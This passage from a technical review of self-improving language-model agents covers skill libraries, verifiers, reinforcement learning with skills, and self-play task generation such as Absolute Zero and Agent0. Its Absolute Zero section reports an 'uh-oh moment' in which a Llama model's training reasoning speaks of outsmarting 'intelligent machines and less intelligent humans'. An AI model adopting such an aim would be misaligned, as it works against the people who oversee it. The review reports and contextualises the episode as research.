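The most direct test of the remedy compares Anti-Persistence with a version that stores its advice for later tasks. Storing the advice lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen's success rate fell by 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 points on WebShop.

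### Evidence for the cycle itself

These losses show that stored rules can do harm, but they may occur because agents retrieve old rules for tasks they don't fit, rather than because bad rules lead to more bad rules. Wang and colleagues therefore searched their logs for signs of the second process. They flagged a rule if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that didn't. In most of six settings, rules were more likely to be flagged if they were drawn from attempts in which the agent had retrieved a flagged rule, by as much as 55 percentage points.

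This is weak evidence, because a rule that agents retrieve mainly on hard tasks will look harmful even if it's correct, and so will new rules drawn from those tasks. The paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group, and it describes the result only as an association.

Another experiment measured the immediate effect of a wrong rule. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct and an incorrect version of each skill for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Qwen solved 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. It solved only about one task fewer with the incorrect skills than with none, so any large damage would have to build up over many rounds, which this experiment didn't test.

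Asking a strong model to approve each rule gave mixed results. For an agent that stores only rules, having GPT-5.5 screen new ones raised the success rate on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### Agents copy the records they retrieve

Trajectories can spread errors too. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right and repeats the mistake when it's wrong. (Stored experience can also weaken an agent's refusals, which a later section covers.)

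The researchers tested an agent that writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on network devices. Each agent started with 100 to 180 records in its memory. The table shows the agents' success rates under different rules for adding records to memory, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Records added | Hospital questions | Driving | Network attacks |
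|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| All | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Those an AI judge accepts | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Those that match the answer key | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Adding every record was worse than adding none, though only slightly for network attacks. The answer key stands in for a careful human reviewer, so the last row shows what a nearly perfect verifier could achieve.

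To isolate the effect of the errors, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same records but with correct paths in place of the stored ones. When the agent kept everything or relied on the AI judge, it fell further and further behind the corrected version. When the answer key was the verifier, it caught up and, after about 2,000 tasks, did slightly better than the corrected version.

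Deleting records can also help, but only with a good verifier. One method removes a record if the agent has retrieved it several times and the results were poor on average. With the answer key, this raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With the AI judge, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the judge sometimes removed useful examples. Removing rarely used records as well, again with the answer key, let the hospital agent reach 42.9% with only 248 records.

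Anti-Persistence keeps failed attempts, but this doesn't contradict these findings because it uses them differently. Xiong and colleagues' agents received stored records as examples to follow, whereas Anti-Persistence labels each attempt with its outcome and can turn failures into warnings. Those labels come from the benchmark, while a deployed agent would have to rely on a fallible verifier.

### Choosing from a larger library

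Even a library of correct skills can become harder to use as it grows. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026; not the Li who wrote the survey cited earlier) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini pick the skill that matched a request from a list of skill names and descriptions. The models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200.

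The results fit the curve

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ),

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved and γ sets how steeply it falls. The fitted κ was 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. Li describes the decline as a phase transition, meaning a sudden drop past a threshold. The fitted curve is more gradual than that, passing through roughly 70% at 50 skills and a little over 40% at 100.

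Similarity between skills explains much of the decline. Li built the library from 40 categories with five skills each. A model that always found the right category and then guessed would score 20%, about what the models scored with all 200 skills. In a separate test, both models chose perfectly among 20 clearly different skills. When the 20 consisted of ten pairs with similar descriptions, such as one skill for adding numbers and one for averaging them, accuracy dropped by 18–30%. Longer instructions made no clear difference. Li advises writing descriptions that emphasize what is unique to each skill and, in large libraries, having the model choose a category first.

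Agents that decide for themselves whether to use a skill may also overlook the right one when others are installed. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested agents with the right skill installed alone or among 9, 19 or 29 randomly chosen others. The agents chose correctly less often with ten skills than with one, but adding more changed the results little. When they missed the right skill, they usually used none rather than a wrong one, much like the agents in SkillsBench that never opened the skills they had written.

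### Merging, repairing and retiring skills

One response is to maintain the library as programmers maintain software. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) uses the term "skill technical debt" for duplicates, outdated code and missing checks that build up without breaking any single skill. SkillOps records what each skill requires, does and produces, how to check the result, and the skill's known failure modes. It merges duplicates, repairs skills that often fail, retires those that are rarely used and adds missing checks. It works from logs and fixed rules, with almost no calls to a language model.

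Cleaning a library of 200 skills raised the success rates of seven existing agents on ALFWorld by only 0 to 2.9 points. SkillOps's own planning agent reached 79.5%, compared with 70.6% for the next best agent. Song and colleagues also report a 31-point lead for SkillOps with 2,000 skills, but in that test the other agents lacked the benchmark's correct action arguments, which SkillOps apparently had.

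The same experiment suggests that a large library need not be a serious problem. The score of a planner based on GPT-4o-mini fell only from 51.0% to 49.4% as the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills, even though most of the skills were deliberately damaged copies by the end. GPT-4o-mini is one of the models that did so badly in Li's test. Picking a near-duplicate may matter less when the goal is to finish a task than when only one choice counts as correct.

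AutoRefine shows how maintenance can fail. Wang and colleagues adapted an early version of it for their ten-round experiment. Every two rounds, their adaptation deleted the lowest-scoring fifth of the skills that agents had retrieved at least three times. A skill's score was its share of successful uses multiplied by log(1 + number of uses). This formula can rank a frequently used skill above a more successful one. A skill with 50 uses and 60% success scores 2.4, while one with four uses and 100% success scores 1.6. The score also doesn't separate skills that helped from skills that were merely used on easy tasks.

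This agent averaged 46.7% over the nine settings, slightly below the 49.0% for stored rules without maintenance. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning, because the adaptation also wrote and retrieved skills differently. Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026) have since redesigned the system in *AutoRefine*. It now compares failed and successful trajectories and stores each lesson as a rule, a skill or a separate subagent with its own limited goal. The new version solved 80.6% of the trip-planning tasks in TravelPlanner, compared with 50.0% for the best alternative.

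### SELM: testing the library before saving it

Like EvoSkill, SELM keeps a change to its library only if the score on a separate set of tasks improves. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, also cap the library at 30 skills and give each one a utility score u, which they update after every batch:

u ← 0.6u + 0.4r̄,

where r̄ is now the average reward on the tasks that used the skill. A skill with a utility of 0.5 whose latest tasks average 0.2 drops to 0.38. Retrieval gives 60% of the weight to utility and 40% to relevance. Skills that fall too low go to a "graveyard", and the system can't add a new skill under a retired name.

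With Claude Opus 4.6 and no coding harness, SELM raised accuracy on SpreadsheetBench from 44.3% to about 57%. The researchers then removed parts of the system:

| Version | Accuracy on SpreadsheetBench |
|---|---|
| SELM | 56.5% |
| Without the graveyard | 50.4% |
| Without utility in retrieval | 49.2% |
| Without utility scores | 46.3% |
| Without the test before saving | 42.5% |
| No skills at all | 44.3% |

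Without the test, the library was slightly worse than having no skills.

Growth alone also failed to improve the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model. Its library grew from five skills to ten in the first pass through the training tasks, but its accuracy on the selection tasks stayed at 17.5%. In the second pass, the system added two skills and marked down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. With the final library, the model scored 36.4% on new tasks, compared with 30.0% without skills.

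SELM scored highest in most of the settings that Hu and colleagues tested. In Claude Code, however, EvoSkill and Memento-Skills both outscored it with Opus 4.6 on OfficeQA, and two other systems outscored it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on research-level mathematics questions.

### PILOT: skills from successful runs

PILOT, a system for long computer tasks, uses two copies of the same model. One works on the task while the other, the supervisor, corrects it along the way and writes down useful procedures as skills. In *PILOT in the Loop*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the system repeatedly through the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which an agent solves by typing commands. The supervisor writes each skill before it knows whether the run will succeed. At the end of the round, the system keeps only the skills from successful runs.

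With GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, the library grew from 62 to 83 skills over 20 rounds, and the best success rate rose from 66.3% to 80.9%. With Kimi K2.6, the library grew from 50 to 81 skills and success rose from 68.5% to 80.9%. By the end, the agents also wrote more than 40% less text per task.

These gains probably overstate how much the skills would help with new tasks. Every round used the same 89 tasks, so the skills may contain saved solutions, as with CoEvoSkills, and the final figures are the best of many rounds. The starting score for GLM-5.1 was also low. PILOT reached 71.9% with the same model in a separate test where every task began afresh, and from that score the gain is 9 points instead of 14.6. But luck and repetition can't easily explain the whole gain, because Pi, the single-agent program on which PILOT runs, also saved skills and repeated the same tasks, and it gained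 only 2.3 points.

Both SELM and PILOT use real task results to decide what to keep. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 screened rules by its own judgment, and the researchers didn't compare Anti-Persistence with a library that has to pass a test like SELM's. *Skill-V* (2026) keeps testing skills after they enter the library. When a skill's own criteria for success disagree with the actual outcome, it treats the case as a counterexample and revises the skill, but saves the revision only if it passes a fixed check.

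## Skill1 and SkillRL: training a model together with its skill library

The agents in the last two sections mostly learn by editing a store of text while the model's weights stay fixed. A model that has never practiced with skills may ignore them or apply them badly, and reinforcement learning can fix this by changing the weights and the library together. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) takes this idea furthest, training one model to search its library, choose a skill, use it and write new skills.

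### The library as part of the state

In reinforcement learning, the state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. For a household agent, this would normally be the task and the condition of the room. Shi and colleagues add the library:

S = (x, e, L),

where x is now just the task instruction, e is the condition of the environment and L is the library. The agent sees only part of this state, namely the task, its current observation and one selected skill. The room resets after each task but the library doesn't, so a skill written during one task changes the situations the agent meets later. Training adjusts the weights θ to raise the average reward r, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

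Each attempt has four steps:

1. The model writes a one-sentence search query. A separate encoder, which training leaves unchanged, finds the five skills with the closest descriptions.
2. The model ranks the five, and the system puts the top one into the prompt.
3. The model acts, for up to 50 steps in ALFWorld.
4. The model reads the record of the attempt and writes a new skill, consisting of a strategy and a description of when to use it. The skill enters the library only if the attempt succeeded.

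In one ALFWorld test, the agent had to heat a plate and put it in a cabinet. The room had stove burners and a microwave, but the burners can't heat plates. The agent found a skill from an earlier task, which recorded that the burners had failed and the microwave had worked. It went straight to the microwave and finished in six actions. The skill also includes the microwave's location, countertop 2, which may be true only of the original room.

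The library starts empty and holds up to 5,000 skills. When it is full, the system removes the skill with the lowest U · log n, where U is a running success score and n is the number of times the agent has selected the skill. Since log 1 is 0, a skill selected only once scores zero however well it worked, so the formula tends to remove new skills first.

### Comparing several attempts at one task

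Skill1 uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model attempts the same task several times, 16 in this case, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i. If 12 of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure −1.73. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, with limits on how much one update can change the model. A single success among 16 attempts has an advantage of about 3.9, so each success affects the update more when successes are rare.

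The filtering method described in the first section discards failed attempts, but here they make the model less likely to repeat what it did. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that comparison.

### Dividing one outcome into three rewards

An attempt may fail because the model chose the wrong skill or because it misused a good one. Working out which decision deserves the credit or blame is known as credit assignment. Skill1 does it with the outcome r and the score U, called the skill's utility. After every attempt, the system updates the utility of all the skills that the search returned:

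U ← 0.95U + 0.05r.

Suppose the search returns three skills, A, B and C, with utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The model ranks them B, A, C and acts on B. It then receives these rewards:

| Decision | Reward if the attempt succeeds | Reward if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Using the skill | 1 | 0 |
| Ranking the skills | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Writing a new skill | 0.10 | −0.90 |

The reward for using a skill is the outcome of the attempt. This reward also trains the search query, which comes at the start of the attempt.

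The reward for ranking measures how closely the model's order matches the order of the utilities, with more weight on the top places. The correct order would earn 1. Here the model earns a little less for preferring B, even if B worked. (The 0.92 uses the utilities as relevance scores in a standard ranking measure called NDCG.)

The reward for writing a skill is r minus the highest utility among the retrieved skills, or 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 after a success. It is small because the library already had a skill associated with success on such tasks. If the best retrieved skill had a utility of 0.2, a success would earn 0.8. This encourages the model to write skills for tasks that the library covers poorly.

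These rewards are rough approximations. After a success, the utility of C rises from 0.30 to 0.335 even though the agent never acted on it, so a useless skill can gain a high score if the search often returns it for easy tasks. *Dynamic Dual-Granularity Skill Bank for Agentic RL* (2026) separates a skill's effect from a task's difficulty by running some attempts in each group without skills.

A bigger weakness is that the reward for writing doesn't depend on the new skill's content. A clear summary and a useless summary of the same attempt would get the same reward. Shi and colleagues accept this because nobody knows at that point in training whether the skill will help with later tasks.

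### What the library contributed

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Averaged over three runs, Skill1 solved 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.9% of WebShop tasks. Earlier researchers had reported 77.6% and 66.1% for the same model trained with GRPO and no library. A fairer comparison for ALFWorld comes from removing parts of Skill1 itself:

| Version | ALFWorld tasks solved |
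|---|---|
| Skill1 | 97.5% |
| No reward for writing | 94.9% |
| No reward for ranking | 94.0% |
| Stores raw trajectories instead of written skills | 92.4% |
| No learned selection | 91.8% |
| No reward for writing or ranking | 90.2% |
| No library | 80.9% |

The library added 9.3 points without the two extra rewards, which added another 7.3. It helped most with tasks that involve heating something or moving two objects, where removing it lowered scores by around 30 points.

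Written skills beat raw trajectories here, but in the previous section's ten-round experiment, stored rules did worse than trajectories on average. Training probably explains some of the difference, because Skill1 trains its model to write and use skills.

GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts, reached 90.8% on ALFWorld without a skill library, so a library isn't the only way to score high. ALFWorld also suits skill libraries because it has six types of household task, so a skill learned in training is likely to fit a test task.

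Skill1 is slower to train than GRPO without a library, taking between 387 and 494 seconds per step compared with about 290. Its library had reached its limit of 5,000 skills by step 100.

### SkillRL and SkillGraph: skills written by a stronger model

*SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses o3, an OpenAI model much stronger than the one being trained, to write the skills. o3 reads the smaller model's successes and failures and writes an initial library of general skills and skills for particular types of task. For ALFWorld, it wrote 12 general skills and 43 task-specific ones. One general skill is to search every plausible place once before going back to any of them. The prompt always includes the general skills, along with up to six task-specific ones that match the task.

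The small model first learns to use skills by imitating demonstrations that o3 writes, 7,500 of them for ALFWorld. It then trains with GRPO. During training, o3 studies new failures and adds skills, bringing the library to 100 skills. Reinforcement learning changes how the model acts, but not how the system writes or retrieves skills.

*SKILLGRAPH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses o3 but records how skills relate to each other. A link can mean that one skill must come before another, that one makes another more effective, or that the two often appear together in successful attempts. The system follows these links to collect up to eight skills and lists them in the order an agent would need them, such as finding an object, picking it up, heating it and then putting it away. It strengthens links used in successful attempts and gradually weakens unused ones. It also drops any skill that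 agents have used at least 20 times with less than 15% success.

All the results below are for Qwen2.5-7B:

| System | Library | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | none | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| SkillRL | two levels of text skills | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| SkillGraph | linked text skills | 93.1% | 84.4% |
| Skill1 | text skills the model writes itself | 97.5% | 82.9% |

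SkillRL's 12.3-point lead over GRPO on ALFWorld seems to depend on both its skills and o3's demonstrations, which the GRPO model hadn't seen. Xia and colleagues attribute the lead directly to the skills, but without the demonstrations, SkillRL solved only 65.2% of the tasks, fewer than GRPO did with no skills. Removing the general skills lowered success to 76.8%, and keeping the initial library unchanged throughout training lowered it to 84.4%.

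The tests of SkillGraph's individual parts are hard to interpret. When the system kept its graph but ignored the links during retrieval, success on ALFWorld fell to 59.4%. Li and colleagues explain that household tasks depend on doing steps in the right order. But SkillRL doesn't order its skills either, and it reached 89.9%, so something else must have lowered that version's score.

### SAGE: rewarding a function when the agent reuses it

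SAGE stores Python functions and tests more directly whether a new skill is worth having. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, train the agent on pairs of similar tasks in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps. The library is empty for the first task, and any function the agent saves there is available for the second. The rewards are

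R₁ = r₁ + b and R₂ = r₂ + b,

where r₁ and r₂ are the outcomes of the two tasks. The bonus b in R₂ is 1 if the agent solves the second task using a function from the first. R₁ includes the bonus only if the agent solved the first task as well. Two successes with reuse therefore earn 2 each, and two successes without reuse earn 1 each. Skill1 rewards a skill before anyone has used it, while SAGE waits to see whether it helps.

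AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios of three similar tasks, and a scenario counts as solved only if the agent completes all three. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B.

| Version | Tasks solved | Scenarios solved | Steps per task | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| SAGE after training, with its library kept empty | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
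| SAGE without the reuse bonus | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 | 1,469 |

Reusing functions accounts for nearly all of the saving in steps. Most of the saving in tokens remains when the library is empty, so it must come from the training. SAGE starts by imitating attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote about as few tokens per task as the finished agent does. Without this outside data, the best version solved 68.3% of tasks, which is no better than GRPO, and 55.3% of scenarios, which is slightly better.

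### Skill-Pro: the same arithmetic with fixed weights

Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Pro*, borrow the mathematics of reinforcement learning but leave the weights alone. Each of their skills has a condition for starting, a procedure and a condition for stopping, the same three parts as the options of Sutton and colleagues. A model proposes rewrites of a skill after reading records of its use. To test a rewrite, the system goes back over the recorded actions and computes

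ρ = π(a | s, new skill) / π(a | s, old skill),

where s is the situation and a is the action the agent took. If the new text would have raised an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, ρ is 1.2. The system multiplies ρ by the action's advantage, limits the effect of large changes, and averages over all the steps. The best rewrite enters the library if its score is above zero. The old skill stays too, until a separate check removes it for poor results, for duplicating another skill or for lack of room.

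This test needs no new attempts, so it takes less compute than the trial runs that EvoSkill and SELM use. But a skill can score well only by making good recorded actions more likely, so teaching a better approach that the agent has never tried doesn't raise its score.

Skill-Pro averaged 0.606 on the code-guessing game Mastermind with Gemma-2-9B, another small open model, compared with 0.388 without skills. With Qwen3-32B, it solved 90% of ALFWorld tasks. The skills it learned for Mastermind took up only 816 tokens in total.

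### When the library is full of mistakes

A wrong skill can mislead any agent, but when the model is also being trained, the skill affects the training data too. The model's attempts follow the skill, and GRPO compares those attempts only with one another. If all 16 include the same unnecessary steps and some still succeed, training reinforces those steps along with everything else in the successful attempts. Deleting the skill later doesn't reverse the change in the weights. Skill1 reduces this risk somewhat because each attempt searches for a skill separately and may use a different one.

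Xia and colleagues tested what happens when the model in training takes over o3's role in SkillRL:

| Model | ALFWorld before training | SkillRL with the model's own skills | SkillRL with o3's skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 42.5% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.2% | 88.5% | 91.4% |

With skills it wrote itself, Qwen scored far below the 77.6% it reaches through GRPO with no library. Kimi K2.5, which has over a trillion parameters, lost only three points without o3. Xia and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of capability before it can write useful skills. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the skills, because o3 had also written the demonstrations.

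Skill1 is strong evidence against such a fixed threshold. It uses the same Qwen model, starts with an empty library and has no teacher, yet solved 97.5% of the tasks. Rewarding the model for writing can't be the main reason, because Skill1 still reached 94.9% without that reward. A more likely explanation is that Skill1 accepts skills only from successful attempts and keeps thousands of them, so a few bad ones do less damage.

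Skill-Pro shows a similar effect with fixed weights. When the system accepted every rewrite without testing it, the Mastermind score fell from 0.606 to 0.453, which was no better than the 0.482 it scored with its initial skills unchanged.

This makes the verifier especially important, as it was for written skills. Li's survey also concludes that the verifier's quality affects reinforcement learning with skills. Skill1 uses the simulator's exact record of success both as the reward and as the test for admitting skills. If a fallible judge replaced that record, one false success would damage both the weights and the library.

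### When the model no longer needs the library

A model that trains with a skill for long enough may start doing what the skill says without reading it. SKILL0 makes this the goal. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, start from SkillRL's library, sorted into six files for ALFWorld, and withdraw it during training. The model may use up to six files in the first stage, three in the second and none in the third. Every ten steps, the system measures how much each file still helps:

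Δ = accuracy with the skill file − accuracy without it.

It drops files that don't help and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to the limit. Early in training, Δ is small because the model hasn't learned to use the skills. It then rises, and finally falls to about zero as the model learns to work without them.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks without skills and 86.3% with them. The same kind of agent trained without any skills solved 78.2%, so the benefit of training with skills lasted after they were removed.

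Models don't fully absorb skills just by training with them. When Lu and colleagues kept all six skill files available throughout training, success dropped by 13.3 points once they took the skills away. Choosing at random which files to keep also hurt performance, and the model then succeeded 62.9% of the time without skills.

SKILL0's input is about 380 tokens per step, compared with 2,210 for SkillRL. Removing the skills accounts for roughly two thirds of the difference. The rest comes from giving the model its history as a compressed image.

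SKILL0 uses the comparison with and without skills only to decide which skills to withdraw. In *SKILLC*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) also use this comparison in the training update, giving extra credit for success without skills. They report gains of 5.5% on ALFWorld and 4.4% on WebShop over the best earlier method of this kind.

It isn't clear how much Skill1's finished model still depends on its library. The 80.9% "no library" result comes from a model trained without one, and Shi and colleagues don't report testing the finished model with an empty library.

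Whether SAGE's library is still useful after training depends on the task. Keeping it empty made almost no difference to single tasks, but lowered the share of complete scenarios from 60.7% to 54.8%. The agent wrote the functions behind that difference while working through the test scenarios, so training couldn't have put them into the weights in advance. SKILL0's method also requires a good set of skills and another round of training for each new kind of task.

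## Absolute Zero: a language model that sets its own training tasks

Skill1 and the related systems learn from tasks that people wrote, but a model gains little from such tasks once it can solve them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) has a language model write its own coding problems and train on its attempts to solve them, while a Python program verifies the attempts. "Zero" refers to the number of human-written problems used in this training, though the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

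Absolute Zero isn't quite an agent in the sense used here, because the model answers each problem without seeing the results of intermediate steps. Two later systems, Agent0 and Tool-R0, extend the idea to models that use tools.

### Three puzzles from one program

The same model plays both roles, proposer and solver. Every problem starts from a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i), and hides one of the three. One program in the paper replaces each number in a list (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0 and 4 stays the same) and adds up the results. Given [1, 2, 3], it returns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. It could yield three kinds of problem:

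| Task type | What the solver sees | What it has to find | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | the program and [1, 2, 3] | the output | compares it with the real output, 4 |
| Abduction | the program and 4 | an input | runs the program on it, so [4] is also correct |
| Induction | five input-output pairs and a short description | the program | runs it on five hidden pairs |

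For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a new program and an input. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes ten inputs and the description. Python computes the outputs, so the proposer doesn't need to supply the answers to its own problems. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden modules such as the one for random numbers, or return different results on two runs.

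Training begins with a single program that returns its input unchanged. The system stores every valid problem. To generate a new deduction or abduction problem, it prompts the proposer with six old ones and an instruction to write something different.

### Rewarding the proposer

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To score a new problem, the system has the solver attempt it eight times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

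r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, one it solves four times earns 0.5, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. Problems that it always or never solves earn a reward of 0, because the solver can't learn from them.

Under this formula, the proposer's average reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about 26% of the time. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. It is lower for almost impossible problems because the solver will often fail all eight attempts, which leaves the proposer with no reward.

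### Results by base model

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Base model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
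| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The larger coding models gained more, and all the Qwen models improved more in mathematics than in coding, although they had practiced only on code. Some of the mathematics gain probably comes from drawing out knowledge the models already had. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 7-billion one and solved none of 60 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. After training, it solved 13.

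The paper's main claim is that Absolute Zero beat models trained on tens of thousands of curated problems, by 1.8 points overall. But this compares the Coder version of Absolute Zero with a rival built on plain Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing systems with the same base model gives a more mixed picture:

| Base model | Absolute Zero | Training on curated problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 50.4 | 42.4 and 44.3 (22,000 coding problems) |
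| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.8 | 46.3 (8,500 mathematics problems), 48.6 (57,000 mathematics and science problems) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.2 | 20.5 (mathematics problems) |

Self-written problems were clearly better only for the Coder model. It's still remarkable that they came so close on the others.

### How much a trained proposer adds

The model could also write problems without being rewarded for writing good ones. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the overall score of the plain 7-billion-parameter model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Hiding the proposer's earlier problems from it lowered the score more, to 43.8, and dropping the induction tasks had the same effect.

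*CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Coder and somewhat different benchmarks. Over three runs, training with Absolute Zero's reward gave averages of 56.9% in coding and 47.7% in mathematics. A single run that trained only the solver reached 55.0% and 48.0%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from solving problems that Python can check, and little from learning to propose them.

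One possible reason is that two equally hard problems can differ in how much they teach. *CompassPlay* rewards the proposer with

r = cos(g, g_ref),

where g is the gradient for the new problem, meaning the direction in which training on it would push the weights, and g_ref is the gradient for 32 human-written mathematics problems. The reward is 1 if both push the weights the same way and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. This raised the averages to 58.4% in coding and 50.4% in mathematics, although the mathematics scores varied by several points between runs. It also gives up the claim to use no human data, even though the solver never trains on the 32 problems.

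### A worrying line of reasoning

During training, the Llama model sometimes wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning. They call this an "uh-oh moment". In their printed example, the model is planning a function whose output is hard to predict, and it writes that its goal is to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

This reasoning is less alarming in context, because the proposer's instructions call for a puzzle that will challenge a test subject, and aiming to outsmart the solver is close to that. The paper gives no sign that the model acted on any wider aim. But the reward depends only on whether the program is valid and how often the solver succeeds, so nothing in the training discourages such reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system like this still needs human oversight, and acknowledge that they did not work out how to manage it safely.

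### Agent0: practice with a code interpreter

*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model. One copy, the curriculum agent, writes questions, and the other, the executor, answers them, running Python code and reading the results as it works. The copies take turns training, both with group-based policy optimization.

Agent0 has no outside source of correct answers. The executor answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the main part of the curriculum agent's reward is

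1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|,

which is highest when half the attempts agree. The agent earns more for questions that lead the executor to use its tool, up to four times per answer, and loses points for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The executor then trains on questions where p̂ is between 0.3 and 0.8.

Untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 49.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks, or 53.2% with the interpreter. Its average rose to 55.1% after one round, 56.5% after two and 58.2% after three, so the interpreter accounts for four of the nine points gained. In the same comparison, Absolute Zero scored 52.6%.

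Training the curriculum agent mattered much more here than training the proposer did in Absolute Zero. With an untrained curriculum agent, the executor scored 46.8% after its own training, lower than before.

Under the voting rule, if six of ten attempts make the same mistake, training rewards those six and penalizes any correct answers among the other four. Agent0 gives less weight to questions with low agreement, which raised the average by two points but doesn't help when most attempts share the same error. The interpreter can prevent arithmetic mistakes but doesn't check whether the model has understood the question.

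### Tool-R0: inventing the tools as well

Many agents call tools, such as a function that searches for flights. In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a generator writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call. A separate solver receives the request and the tools and has to produce the call. In the first round, a typical task has a one-sentence request and one tool. By the third, a request might be for a flight and a hotel with matching dates, which takes two coordinated calls.

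The generator earns full marks for difficulty if between 25% and 75% of the solver's eight attempts match its answer. Outside that range the reward declines gradually, but it drops to zero if no attempt matches. The three systems therefore prefer different levels of difficulty:

| Attempts that succeed (for Agent0, agree) | Absolute Zero | Agent0 | Tool-R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
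| 2 in 8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 in 8 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 in 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 7 in 8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 8 in 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

A program checks that the tool in the generator's answer is on the list, that no required detail is missing, and that details such as dates appear in the request. The system then keeps tasks where the solver's answers agree with the generator's. The system never runs a real tool, so a tool call can pass every check and still not be what the user wanted.

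After three rounds, the average score on five tool-calling tests rose from 15% to 31% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 25% to 48% for one with 1.5 billion and from 44% to 49% for one with 3 billion. Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four curated datasets, the best of which gave an average of 46.1%. They report 47.8% for Tool-R0, but its scores on the five tests average 47.3%. Tool-R0's small lead depends on one test, where it scored 83% and the model trained on the best curated dataset scored 73%. On another test, Tool-R0 scored 51% and that model scored 62%.

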